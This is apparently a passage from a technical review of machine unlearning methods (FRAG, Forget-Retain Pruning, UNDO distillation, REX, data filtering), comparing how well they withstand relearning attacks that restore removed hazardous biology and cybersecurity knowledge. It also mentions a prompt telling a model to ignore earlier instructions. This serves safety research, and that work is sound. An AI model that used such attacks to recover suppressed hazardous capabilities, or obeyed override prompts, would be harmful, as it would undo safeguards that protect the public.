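| Method | Epochs of unlearning | Test accuracy | Forgotten pictures correct | Test accuracy after relearning | Forgotten pictures correct after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting | 1 | 93.8% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 100.0% |
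| Catastrophic forgetting | 100 | 88.2% | 41.8% | 92.8% | 66.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 84.5% | 43.5% | 90.1% | 61.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 86.0% | 45.8% | 89.6% | 58.6% |

Weight Distortion resisted relearning after a single epoch, which would take about a minute and a half at the speed of Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments. Its test accuracy was about nine points below the 93.8% of a model that had forgotten nothing. Further training on the retain set recovered more than half of the lost accuracy and brought back only some of the forgotten images. Across the team's experiments, the most resistant methods had the lowest test accuracy, and the team describes this as a fundamental tension.

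The accuracy loss was smaller on Imagenette, which has larger images. Weight Dist Reg scored 83.7% on test images, compared with 87.3% for the reference model. After relearning, it correctly classified 73.9% of the forgotten images, compared with 63.5% for the reference model and 93.4% for SCRUB, which pushes predictions on the forget set away from the original model's.

All these results come from single runs. The account of a larger network is also inconsistent, describing Weight Dist Reg first as susceptible to relearning and then as highly robust.

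Rounding did not restore accuracy on the forgotten pictures in any of the classifiers the team tested. That accuracy stayed level until precision fell to about 8 bits, when the whole model stopped working. A model can therefore withstand rounding and still relearn almost everything it had forgotten.

### The reply: which weights moved?

The distance between the original and edited weights counts every weight equally, so random noise can score as well as a careful edit. Chen and colleagues argue that robust unlearning should change the weights that matter for the forget set and leave alone the weights that matter for everything else. They reason that a weight's gradient is proportional to the signal entering it. If that signal is near zero on retain texts, further training on those texts can hardly move the weight, and an edit there will survive. The argument is weaker against an attacker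 who has forget texts, because those texts can bring the signal back.

The team calls its measure the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG). For the weight that connects input j to output i, it uses two importance scores:

$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^f_j}{x^r_j+\epsilon},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^r_j}{x^f_j+\epsilon}$$

W is the original weight, x^f and x^r are the average strengths of the input signal on forget and retain texts, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With D as the squared change in each weight,

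$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\gamma\cos(R,D),\qquad \gamma=1$$

The cosine measures how closely two patterns match, regardless of their size. Suppose a model has two weights of equal magnitude. The signal into the first weight is 3 on forget texts and 1 on retain texts, and the signal into the second is 1 on forget texts and 3 on retain texts. F is then (3, 0.33) and R is (0.33, 3). Updating only the first weight gives a FRAG of 0.99 − 0.11, or 0.88. Updating both weights equally gives a FRAG of zero, and doubling that update doubles the distance but leaves FRAG at zero.

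FRAG is quick to calculate because it doesn't require running an attack. On one workstation chip, it took 25 seconds for a 1-billion-parameter model, while the shortest relearning attack took about 30 minutes.

Chen and colleagues tested how well FRAG and distance predict how much forgotten text returns after training on forget and retain texts together. They used 30 models that had forgotten biographies of invented authors, leaving out any that had collapsed. A higher score should mean less relearning, so a good predictor should have a correlation near −1. The rank correlation was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. Without the six models made by the team's own pruning method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

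The published FRAG correlations don't match the scores printed for the individual models. Across the 24 models that don't use the team's own method, those scores give a correlation of −0.10 for distance, as published, but only about −0.30 for FRAG. Rounding in the printed scores could bring that to −0.38 at most. The published correlations may come from a different version of the measure, but the printed scores give FRAG a much smaller advantage over distance than the headline figures do.

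FRAG mainly separates pruning, which changes a few weights a lot, from ordinary training, which changes nearly all of them slightly. Among ordinary training methods, it is a poor predictor of robustness. RMU had the highest average FRAG of these methods at both model sizes, but models trained with it relearned the most.

### Forget-Retain Pruning and its price

The team turned the same idea into an unlearning method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP). It ranks the weights in each row of a layer and sets the highest-scoring ones to zero, usually 3% of them:

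$$S_{ij}=\mathrm{rank}(F_{ij})-\beta\,\mathrm{rank}(R_{ij})+\lambda\,\mathrm{rank}(|W_{ij}|)$$

The retain penalty β steers pruning away from weights that matter for retain texts, and λ steers it toward large weights so that removing them has an effect.

In the largest test, the team removed cybersecurity knowledge from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and then trained each model for one pass on retain data. Selective Pruning is an older method that removes whole neurons. The noise rows are controls in which the team made random changes and attempted no unlearning.

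| Version | Update size | FRAG × 100 | Cyber accuracy | Cyber accuracy after relearning | MMLU | Above-chance MMLU kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.583 | 0.581 | 0.788 | 100% |
| RMU | 26 | 0.185 | 0.479 | 0.552 | 0.782 | 99% |
| Selective Pruning | 464 | 3.149 | 0.515 | 0.513 | 0.764 | 96% |
| FRP (β = 0) | 443 | 9.198 | 0.429 | 0.417 | 0.668 | 78% |
| GradDiff | 507 | 0.004 | 0.245 | 0.275 | 0.726 | 88% |
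| Smaller noise | 202 | 0.394 | 0.582 | 0.557 | 0.778 | 98% |
| Larger noise | 404 | 0.394 | 0.562 | 0.535 | 0.740 | 91% |

After relearning, the FRP model scored 0.417 on cybersecurity and the RMU model scored 0.552, where lower is better. But FRP lowered MMLU from 0.788 to 0.668, a loss of 22% of the original model's above-chance score, while RMU lost about 1%. FRP also left half of the above-chance cybersecurity accuracy in place. The relearning attack was mild, since it used no cybersecurity texts.

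The GradDiff result fits the theory poorly. Chen and colleagues label this model degenerate and leave it out of their ranking, yet it had a higher MMLU score than FRP at release and much lower cybersecurity accuracy after relearning. It also had the largest update and the lowest FRAG, so distance would have predicted its resistance better than FRAG. GradDiff may have ruined the model's writing, as it did in Che and colleagues' comparison, but Chen and colleagues report no fluency test for GradDiff or FRP that could settle this.

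### Does pruning dominate the frontier?

Raising β spares more of the weights used for the retain texts, which protects general ability but weakens the forgetting. The next table shows this for the models that forgot invented authors. Utility runs from 0 to 1 and combines nine measures of how well a model handles what it should keep. Extraction strength is the share of an answer that the model can complete when given the part before it, so at 0.2 it can write the last fifth.

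| Model and method | Utility after unlearning | Extraction strength after unlearning | Extraction strength after relearning | Update size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, never saw the forget texts | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.071 | – |
| 1B, FRP, β = 0 | 0.384 | 0.055 | 0.104 | 111.5 |
| 1B, FRP, β = 0.15 | 0.494 | 0.099 | 0.201 | 81.4 |
| 1B, NPO | 0.487 | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.7 |
| 3B, never saw the forget texts | 0.658 | 0.064 | 0.082 | – |
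| 3B, FRP, β = 0 | 0.499 | 0.068 | 0.147 | 182.2 |
| 3B, FRP, β = 0.05 | 0.555 | 0.093 | 0.195 | 162.3 |
| 3B, NPO | 0.663 | 0.082 | 0.281 | 1.5 |

On the 1-billion-parameter model, raising β to 0.15 recovered about half of the utility lost to pruning but nearly doubled extraction strength after relearning. That version still beats NPO on both measures. On the 3-billion-parameter model, NPO lost no utility while both versions of FRP lost a lot, so FRP and NPO are both on the Pareto frontier.

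Chen and colleagues claim in their introduction that FRP dominates strong baselines at every matched level of utility. They are more careful in their results section, where they write that FRP does not dominate on both axes. They base the claim on a matched comparison with only RMU, on the smaller model. FRP let 1.9 to 4.9 times less text return than RMU at similar utility, which is a substantial advantage. They did not compare FRP with NPO at matched utility, or test either pruning method at the high utility that NPO and RMU reach on the larger model.

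NPO looks even stronger in a separate set of tests, where a different NPO version of the smaller model had a utility of 0.568, against 0.405 for FRP. After one epoch of relearning, extraction strength was 0.137 for NPO and 0.120 for FRP, so FRP gave up a lot of utility for a small gain. After ten epochs, the figures were 0.820 and 0.752, compared with 0.365 for a model that had never seen the forget texts, so pruning had slowed relearning but not prevented it.

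### Choosing the direction of the update

An update can also be selective about the directions in which it changes a model's activations. Activations vary a lot along a few directions, the dominant components, and only slightly along many others, the minor components. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of those changes. They derive an approximate formula for the share of a change that T steps of relearning undo:

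$$\text{recovery}_k\approx 1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

Here σ_k² is the variance of the activations along component k, and c is a constant. An attack long enough to undo 95% of the change along a dominant component undoes only 3% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. The derivation treats training as linear and assumes that the attacker's data has the same dominant components as the forget set.

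Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) therefore removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the forget loss. The team combined it with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), an earlier method that removes dominant components from the gradients. They tested both on an 8-billion-parameter model, with RMU and with a loss called MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of some layers to be perpendicular to their original direction. The attack trained on 80% of the cybersecurity facts, and the test covered the other 20%.

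| Method | MMLU | Cyber accuracy | Cyber accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU with CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU with both | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
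| MLP Breaking with both | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MCU alone gave little resistance and slightly lowered MMLU. CIR improved both resistance and capability, and adding MCU to it improved resistance further. The best combination kept 99% of the original model's above-chance MMLU score, and its prediction error on Wikipedia text rose by 0.1%. This is much better than FRP's result, although the attacks and models differ.

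The benefit was more uneven for biology, where selectivity removed most of the damage to MMLU but added little robustness. Adding CIR to RMU raised MMLU from 45.5% to 63.7% but lowered accuracy after relearning only from 49.8% to 47.6%.

An informal result is consistent with this. In a comment on *Unlearning needs to be more selective*, an Alignment Forum progress report, a researcher describes lowering WMDP accuracy from 40% to 28% with a tiny rise in retain loss and no retain training. The drop withstood fine-tuning on texts that share little information with the target. The comment also sensibly recommends comparing methods by stopping each one at the same small amount of damage and seeing which has removed the most knowledge.

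The optimiser also affects where an update falls. The usual one, AdamW, adjusts each weight almost independently. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, instead treat each layer's weights as a matrix. They split its gradient G into directions and strengths, G = UΣVᵀ, and discard the strengths Σ:

$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,UV^\top$$

If a gradient has strengths of 10 and 0.1 along two directions, ordinary gradient descent moves the weights 100 times further along the first. A spectral update moves them equally far along both, so the weaker one gets a larger share of the change.

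In a test of forgetting invented authors, the best spectral version of NPO raised a 1-billion-parameter model's utility from 0.48 to 0.56 when the forget set was 5% of the data. With a 10% forget set, its utility was 0.58, against 0.59 for AdamW. Sophia, another ordinary optimiser, came within 0.01 of the spectral version's utility in both cases, so the advantage depends heavily on which optimiser is used for comparison. Choi and colleagues state that spectral updates also reduce how much forgotten information the model recovers under relearning.

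### Size, placement or both?

Making a weight change larger itself reduces capability. In the Qwen experiment, doubling the random noise raised the MMLU loss from 1.0 to 4.8 points, and even the larger amount barely lowered cybersecurity accuracy. But four very different changes of roughly similar size, between 404 and 507, lowered MMLU by 2.4 to 12.0 points, and where the change fell must account for much of that range. FRP had both the highest FRAG score and the largest MMLU loss, so a high FRAG score does not guarantee a small capability loss.

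The clearest evidence on placement comes from comparing FRP with Selective Pruning on the 1-billion-parameter model. At nearly equal update sizes (89 and 86), FRP let less than half as much text return, but its utility was also lower (0.483 against 0.539). A lighter FRP setting, with 1% of weights pruned, was both more robust and less damaging than Selective Pruning with a larger update. FRP's update size was 78 and its utility 0.520, against 120 and 0.499 for Selective Pruning. After relearning on retain texts, extraction strength rose by 0.041 with FRP and by 0.069 with Selective Pruning.

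For relearning, then, the capability lost in making a model robust seems to depend more on where the weights change than on how much. The results with CIR suggest that a well-placed change can keep the loss on MMLU close to zero. Rounding is different, because a change to any weight is lost unless it is large enough to move the weight to another level. FRP should do well under rounding, since zero is one of the levels and a pruned weight stays there. A method that spreads a small, well-placed change over many weights could still lose that change at 4 bits. Xiao and colleagues' experiments on cybersecurity and biology measured relearning, so they don't show whether the robustness they achieved with little capability loss would survive rounding.

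## How much compute does robustness through distillation take?

Most of the methods described so far edit the trained weights, so an attacker can exploit any target knowledge the edit leaves in them. Distillation instead trains a student network to copy the predictions of a teacher network. If the teacher is an unlearned model whose predictions no longer reveal the target knowledge, a student that starts from randomly initialized weights has little to learn it from. But the student must also relearn everything the model was supposed to keep, which takes far more compute than the unlearning did.

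### Unlearn-and-Distill

Lee and colleagues call the simplest form of this idea Unlearn-and-Distill. Ordinary unlearning first suppresses the target in the original model. A randomly initialised network of the same design then learns to match the suppressed model's probabilities for the next token:

$$\min_{\theta_S}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta_S}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

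Here θ_S is the student's weights and x is text from the original pretraining data, including the forget texts. In the experiment on removing Korean, a teacher unlearned with MaxEnt spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary whenever x is Korean. The student copies these predictions, which contain almost no information about the language.

The team tried GradDiff, MaxEnt and RMU as the first step, using the same small bilingual and arithmetic models as in its experiment on copying a filtered teacher. The students relearned the target more slowly than their teachers, and some took nearly as long as the filtered reference model. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems, a skill it should have kept. The figures for MaxEnt were 1.3% and 80%. A student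 can copy any skill the teacher still shows, so distillation doesn't make up for poor unlearning.

Only the unlearning step needs labelled texts, which Lee and colleagues say make up less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. Their settings for the language experiment allow up to 820,000 forget tokens with GradDiff or MaxEnt and 4.1 million with RMU. Those would be 0.04% and 0.2% of 2 billion tokens, which is more than 0.01% but still far less than labelling a whole corpus would require.

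*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) offers some independent support for the mechanism. It found that students memorise much less of their training data than models fine-tuned on it in the usual way, and that what they do memorise is mostly easy examples. But memorising passages is narrower than knowing a whole language, and the study did not involve unlearned teachers.

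Training a student from random weights takes a lot of compute. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, each student trained for as many steps as the pretraining of the model it replaced.

### UNDO: damage the weights, then repair them

To reduce this cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which destroys only part of what the old weights contain. It has three steps:

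1. **Suppress.** An ordinary method such as MaxEnt unlearns the target. The result serves as the teacher.
2. **Add noise.** A copy of the teacher becomes the student, and the method shrinks its weights and mixes in random noise.
3. **Distil.** The student learns to match the teacher's predictions until it reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once.

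The second step follows the formula

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

N is noise drawn by Xavier initialisation, a standard way to set a new network's starting weights. The mixing coefficient α sets how much of the old weights to destroy, and β scales the noise. The weights don't change when α is 0, and when α and β are both 1, the student is a fresh network and UNDO becomes Unlearn-and-Distill.

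The main experiments used a β of 0.1, so most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights. For example, if a weight is 0.50, the noise drawn for it is −0.30 and α is 0.6, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 − 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.182. Shrinking alone would have given 0.200.

In the team's trials, changing β between 0.05 and 1.0 usually affected robustness much less than changing α did. Distillation also took more steps at higher values of α. In informal tests, adding the noise all at once led to faster distillation than adding the same total over several rounds.

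UNDO resembles the weight-distance methods that Siddiqui and colleagues tested on image classifiers. With β at 0, the noise step moves the model by exactly α times the length of its weight vector, so an α of 0.6 is a very large update. UNDO differs in its repair step, which trains the student on a suppressed teacher's predictions instead of on the retain set.

The 95% rule can hide some loss of capability because it compares the student with the teacher, which unlearning has already damaged. In the arithmetic experiment, MaxEnt lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%. Training could therefore stop with the student at 75.5%, 12 points below the original model.

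### Robustness and training steps in small models

Lee and colleagues place each UNDO model on a scale between the suppressed model and the filtered one:

$$\text{robustness}=\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}},\qquad \text{compute}=\frac{S_{\text{UNDO}}}{S_{\text{filtered}}}$$

P is performance on the target after a relearning attack, and S is the number of training steps. Suppose an attack brings multiplication accuracy to 90% in the unlearned model, 70% in the UNDO model and 50% in the filtered model. UNDO's robustness is then (70 − 90)/(50 − 90), or 50%.

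Relearning can still succeed at a robustness of 100%. Even the filtered arithmetic model, which had never trained on multiplication or division, reached about 50% accuracy after relearning. The attacks followed the same recipe as in the experiment with the filtered teacher, and used up to 8 million Korean tokens or 2 million arithmetic tokens.

The team tested values of α from 0.1 to 0.8, with five random seeds. In the language experiment, robustness rose roughly in proportion to compute, and an α of 0.2 was enough to slow relearning noticeably. In the arithmetic experiment, robustness rose more steeply with compute at first, but meaningful gains appeared only once α reached about 0.55.

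UNDO reached half the robustness of the filtered model with about 30% of that model's training steps. With α at 0.6, the student needed about 35% of the pretraining data to recover in the language experiment and about 20% in the arithmetic experiment. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model with 60–80% of the compute. Lee and colleagues report the same range in the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper.

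These are large amounts of compute for a method that starts with a working model. None of the small-model results come close to getting most of the robustness with 1% of the pretraining compute.

### Training steps are not arithmetic

The figure of 60–80% counts training steps, and a distillation step involves more arithmetic than a pretraining step because the teacher has to process the text too. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a formula for the total:

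$$\text{operations}\approx 3F(N_S)D_S+F(N_T)\big(\delta^{\text{Lgt}}_T D_S+\delta^{\text{Pre}}_T\,3D_T\big)$$

N_S and N_T are the numbers of weights in the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens each trains on. F(N) is the compute for a forward pass on one token, about 2N operations. The first δ applies to the teacher's predictions and the second to the teacher's training. Each δ is 1 if the developer has to supply the compute for that part and 0 if it is already covered.

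In UNDO, the teacher and student are the same size, and the teacher already exists. Training the student takes about 6 operations per weight per token, and the teacher's forward pass adds 2. By this calculation, which is not in Lee and colleagues' paper, 60–80% of the steps needed to train a new model on filtered data becomes about 80–107% of the arithmetic. At the upper end, UNDO saves no compute except what filtering the data would take.

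The calculation assumes that distillation and pretraining steps process the same amount of text. That holds for arithmetic, where the settings list 360 texts per step for both. For language, they list 240 per distillation step and 400 per pretraining step. If both ran on the same number of chips, the corrected range for language would be 48–64%, which is a real saving.

A developer who wants to try several values of α could store the teacher's predictions and reuse them, which would make the first δ zero after the first run. But storing them for 300 million tokens would take roughly 150 terabytes, because Gemma models have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and the full set of probabilities for one position takes about half a megabyte at 16-bit precision.

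Distillation may also take less compute than the results from these small models indicate. Their pretraining was short, so any repair looks long in comparison. The experiments also used the default temperature of 1. This setting controls how flat the teacher's probabilities are, and another value might have let the student learn faster. The exact percentages are therefore less informative than the general pattern, in which more damage brought more robustness and a longer repair.

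### UNDO on a real pretrained model

Lee and colleagues then applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to remove hazardous biology or cybersecurity knowledge. At first they used the texts supplied with WMDP, and most methods did poorly, particularly in biology. The researchers suspected that the forget and retain texts differed in so many superficial ways that a model could learn to tell them apart without losing the knowledge. They had Gemini Flash rewrite the texts as questions and answers, which made the two sets look alike.

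After unlearning with MaxEnt or RMU, they set α to 0.25 and β to 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter. They then distilled on 300 million tokens. Educational web pages and Wikipedia each made up 35% of the text, and most of the rest was synthetic instructions and answers. Each run took about seven hours on one H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

UNDO slowed relearning for both subjects and with both starting methods, on average over four seeds. It also lowered MMLU by an average of 4.88 points. Stronger damage turned out to be much harder to repair with the same amount of data:

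| α | MMLU after distillation | Above-chance MMLU kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 80% |
| 0.35 | 0.37 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0% |

An α of 0.6 worked well in the small models but reduced Gemma to chance-level accuracy. At 0.25, Gemma remained usable, but UNDO's combination of robustness and MMLU score was only about as good as that of rival methods, which it had clearly beaten on the small models.

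MMLU was the only test of what the model retained, so UNDO's effect on fluency is unknown. The position paper *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns that a student can match its teacher's headline score while losing other abilities. That risk seems serious here because Gemma's distillation data was much narrower than an ordinary pretraining corpus. If the model lost some of its ability to program or write in other languages, MMLU would probably not reveal it.

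### Why the advantage shrank

Lee and colleagues blame too little training. Some arithmetic shows how far short of the small-model experiments the Gemma run fell.

The unlearning stage ran for 90 steps, each on 40 texts of 256 tokens, or about 0.9 million tokens. Distillation used 300 million, about 325 times as many. That was still only 0.015% of the 2 trillion tokens on which Google had pretrained Gemma-2-2B, whereas the small models had needed 35% and 20% to recover from an α of 0.6.

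If Gemma also needed 35% of its pretraining tokens, distillation would take 700 billion tokens, about 2,300 times as many as the team used. At the speed of the team's runs, that would take roughly 16,000 hours on an H200, or about $49,000 at an assumed $3 per hour. Including the teacher's forward passes, distillation would use about 47% as much compute as pretraining.

This estimate may be far too high. Gemma-2-2B has about 2.6 billion weights and was pretrained on nearly 800 tokens per weight, compared with 20 for the bilingual model. If the tokens needed for repair scale with model size rather than pretraining length, Gemma would need about 18 billion, based on the bilingual model's 7 distillation tokens per weight. That would take about 400 hours and cost less than $1,500. Nobody has measured the true figure, but it could well lie between the two estimates, since a model that has learned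 more per weight should have more to recover.

The team also lacked Gemma's original training data and used a public substitute. A student model can only recover abilities that its distillation texts exercise, so the substitute may have slowed or limited the recovery. Lee and colleagues expect developers with the original data and more chips to get better results, which is plausible, but the Gemma experiments don't test it.

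The targets also differ in how much they overlap with what the model should retain. Korean and English texts are easy to tell apart, and a teacher can be useless at Korean while its predictions on English text pass on no Korean to the student. Hazardous biology overlaps with ordinary biology, so a teacher that still predicts harmless virology well will pass on some of what an attacker needs, and a longer distillation run would pass on more of it. More compute might therefore restore Gemma's MMLU score without restoring the large advantage seen with Korean.

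### Would a classifier do the same job for less?

The unlearned teacher may not be necessary. An RMU model seems, roughly, to produce noise when text looks harmful and otherwise predict as before. If so, distilling from it amounts to running a hidden classifier over the pretraining data. It might take less compute to label the same small sample of texts, train an explicit classifier on them, and have a new model skip every token the classifier flags. Training the new model on the text itself would also avoid the teacher's forward passes, which account for a quarter of the arithmetic in distillation.

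One of the answers Lee's team has given is that unlearning works on behaviour that developers have already observed. Harmful abilities can arise from unexpected combinations of harmless texts, so it is hard to know in advance what to filter. A developer can keep adjusting the suppressed model until it behaves well and only then distil it, whereas the effects of a filter become clear only after training. This advantage is limited, because a suppressed model that refuses to help with a weapon may still predict the relevant pretraining texts quite well, and the student copies those predictions.

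The team also argues that its method needs far fewer labels than filtering. That is true compared with labelling a whole corpus by hand, but the proposed classifier would also be trained on a small labelled sample.

A better argument is that unwanted knowledge can leak through the teacher's predictions even when the data is filtered. Suppose the aim is to remove the fact that a company has a data centre in one city, but keep the fact that it has another elsewhere. Even if a filter deletes every sentence about the first city, an ordinary teacher gives some probability to both cities when it processes a harmless sentence about the second, so the student learns about both. In a preliminary experiment with simple children's stories, filtering the distillation data did not stop the student from acquiring the unwanted ability. Filtering did work with Korean and English, where the contexts are very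 different.

Leakage is a good reason not to combine a filter with an ordinary teacher, but it is not a reason to avoid filtering in ordinary pretraining, which has no teacher. An unlearned teacher can also leak. When the team unlearned a model's ability to tell stories involving trees and distilled that model into a student, the student was still vulnerable to relearning.

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a similar leak in models that take both images and text. Its teacher receives a prompt to treat the answer as unknown, but tends to complete a forgotten answer once the student has written part of it. The method therefore sets the probability of the forgotten tokens to zero before distillation and rescales the rest. If the teacher gave the forgotten name 0.5 and two alternatives 0.3 and 0.2, the student would learn from 0, 0.6 and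 0.4. This works when the developer can list the tokens to remove, as with a name, but no such list exists for a field such as virology.

Developers can also train against the flagged texts instead of skipping them. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical texts out of a pretraining corpus and used some of them for one step of gradient ascent after every 50 ordinary steps, which adds about 2% to the number of steps. With a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring the model's prediction error down to that of an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. On a smaller model, plain gradient ascent gave a better tradeoff than distilling from weaker teachers on the medical texts.

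A classifier looks simpler for a developer who is going to train from scratch anyway. UNDO is more useful when the model already exists and the developer discovers the hazard late. A light UNDO run, using perhaps 10% of the compute of full retraining, could also serve as a trial before a developer commits to distilling the whole model.

### When distillation is already planned

Many developers distil large models into smaller ones because smaller models are cheaper to run. Lee and colleagues give Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 as examples. These developers would distil anyway, so the only extra compute they need for robustness is what it takes to unlearn the teacher first.

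Suppose a developer plans to distil a 70-billion-parameter teacher into a fresh 8-billion-parameter student over a trillion tokens. Training the student takes about 4.8 × 10²² operations by the formula above, and the teacher's predictions take 1.4 × 10²³. Unlearning the teacher with the 0.9 million tokens that Lee and colleagues used for Gemma takes about 3.9 × 10¹⁷ operations, which adds 0.0002% to the total. A hundred trial runs to find good settings would add 0.02%.

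Distillation takes by far the least compute of any route to robustness if it works as well as it did in the small experiments, but this depends on several conditions.

- **The student has to start from new or badly damaged weights.** Some developers may prefer to build the student by cutting down the teacher, because it then learns faster. Such a student would inherit some of the weights that hold the suppressed knowledge.
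- **The student should learn only from the teacher's predictions.** If the training also rewards the student for predicting the text itself, any hazardous text in the corpus will teach it the target directly.
- **Unlearning has to come early.** Developers usually distil the base model and train it to follow instructions afterwards. They would have to suppress the hazard before seeing how the finished model behaves, and then keep it out of the later training data.
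- **The result has to carry over to smaller students.** Lee and colleagues' students were all the same size as their teachers, so the usual commercial case is untested.

Distillation does not protect the larger teacher model. A developer who releases the weights of both teacher and student still has to make the teacher robust by some other means.

The student also loses capability, because it inherits the damage that unlearning did to its teacher, in addition to whatever it loses by being smaller. In the language experiment, MaxEnt hardly affected the teacher's English, raising its prediction error from 4.94 to 4.99. The eight-point drop on addition and subtraction was much more serious. Since distillation provides the resistance to relearning, a developer should choose the unlearning method mainly for how little it harms the teacher.

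### Cheaper variants from 2026

UNDO takes a lot of compute largely because it damages the whole network, however small the target is. For a given α, removing one fact would take about as much repair as removing a language. The most closely related work from 2026 explores ways to avoid this and does not repeat UNDO on larger models.

Some methods distil into the existing weights without damaging them first. *DUET* (2026) uses the original model as its teacher, with a prompt that makes it withhold the target knowledge, and trains the student to behave the same way without the prompt. On 500 questions about Harry Potter, the prompted teacher scored 4.5, but 37.6 when the user told it to ignore earlier instructions. The same instruction raised the student's score only from 6.0 to 7.3. DUET protects well against a hostile prompt and uses a small fraction of UNDO's compute, but this result doesn't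 show that the student would resist further training.

*SHRED* (2026) also has a model learn from its own predictions, after lowering the scores of the tokens it should forget. It needs no retain set, because the model's unaltered predictions on harmless tokens preserve the rest of its behaviour. *SHRED* reports resistance to relearning attacks, but there is reason for caution because the student keeps its old weights. Lee and colleagues found that a student that kept its old weights could copy a filtered teacher almost perfectly and still relearn Korean quickly.

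It may be possible to damage only the weights that matter most for the target. Lee's team considers targeted noise promising but has not tested it in UNDO. *RepSelect* gives some reason for optimism, although it makes selective edits and involves no distillation. Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, its reduction in the probability of unwanted answers after relearning attacks was 4 to 40 times as large as the best rival's. On one dataset, ten forget examples produced more than half of the full effect.

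*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces REX, a method that moves hazardous knowledge to a part of the model that a developer can delete. REX works on mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. REX adds eight new experts to every layer and lets hazardous texts update only those experts and the router. The developer then deletes the new experts and cleans up what remains with a light round of RMU.

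On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights, this lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 83.2% to 32.4%. MMLU fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, so the model kept 91% of its above-chance score. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, WMDP-Bio accuracy was 42.8% with REX and 78.3% with RMU.

But the comparison favours REX, because the team attached the new experts during fine-tuning, where they absorbed much of what the model learned about the target, and removed them before the test. Someone who downloads the public version has no such experts to absorb the hazardous knowledge. The result therefore supports REX as a way for developers to keep training their own models safely, but is weaker evidence that it resists attackers. On another model, Intern-S2, WMDP-Bio accuracy rose from 29.6% to 55.0% even with this advantage. The comparison covered nine methods but not UNDO.

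Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested unlearning methods that take less compute at the AI company Reflection, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. No method both removed a capability selectively and withstood attack. In one experiment, they removed the ability to write Perl code by editing a single layer. All five resulting models regained at least half of their lost performance after training on eight examples.

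Proud and Fram now plan to try deeper edits followed by repair, such as resetting part of a model's activation space and distilling harmless behaviour back from a filtered teacher. That would reduce the risk of leakage, but it requires training the filtered teacher first. If the teacher has to be as large as the model under repair, training it would take as much compute as the retraining that UNDO tries to avoid. A teacher a tenth of the size, trained on the same number of tokens, would take about a tenth of the compute, but it might not be able to restore everything the larger model had lost.

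## Is it cheaper to keep the knowledge out during pretraining?

A model trained without the target data is the standard for real removal because it has no old knowledge to recover. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) calls data filtering "a gold standard of unlearning". Retraining on filtered data is also the baseline for compute, because a developer can always do that instead of unlearning. A method that takes as much compute as retraining needs some other advantage to be worth using.

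To filter the training data, the developer has to find the unwanted texts and then train a model on what remains. If the model hasn't been trained yet, only the search is extra work, because the training would happen anyway. If it has, the developer also has to repeat the entire training run.

### The cost of finding the unwanted texts

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured the compute needed to filter the training data for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 550 billion tokens. A keyword search first flags documents that contain at least two of 6,178 terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on hazardous biology. A small classifier then selects which of the flagged documents to discard. The keyword search runs on ordinary processors and clears more than 90% of documents, so the classifier has relatively few to process.

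Training the model took 3.14 × 10²² operations. Building the filter and applying it to all the data took 2.6 × 10²⁰, or 0.83% as many. About 70% of the filtering compute went into preparing the classifier, mainly having larger models write and label examples for it. This preparation doesn't grow with the amount of data. Running the classifier took about 0.25% of the training compute. A larger model trained on the same text would need the same filtering, so the percentage should fall as models grow.

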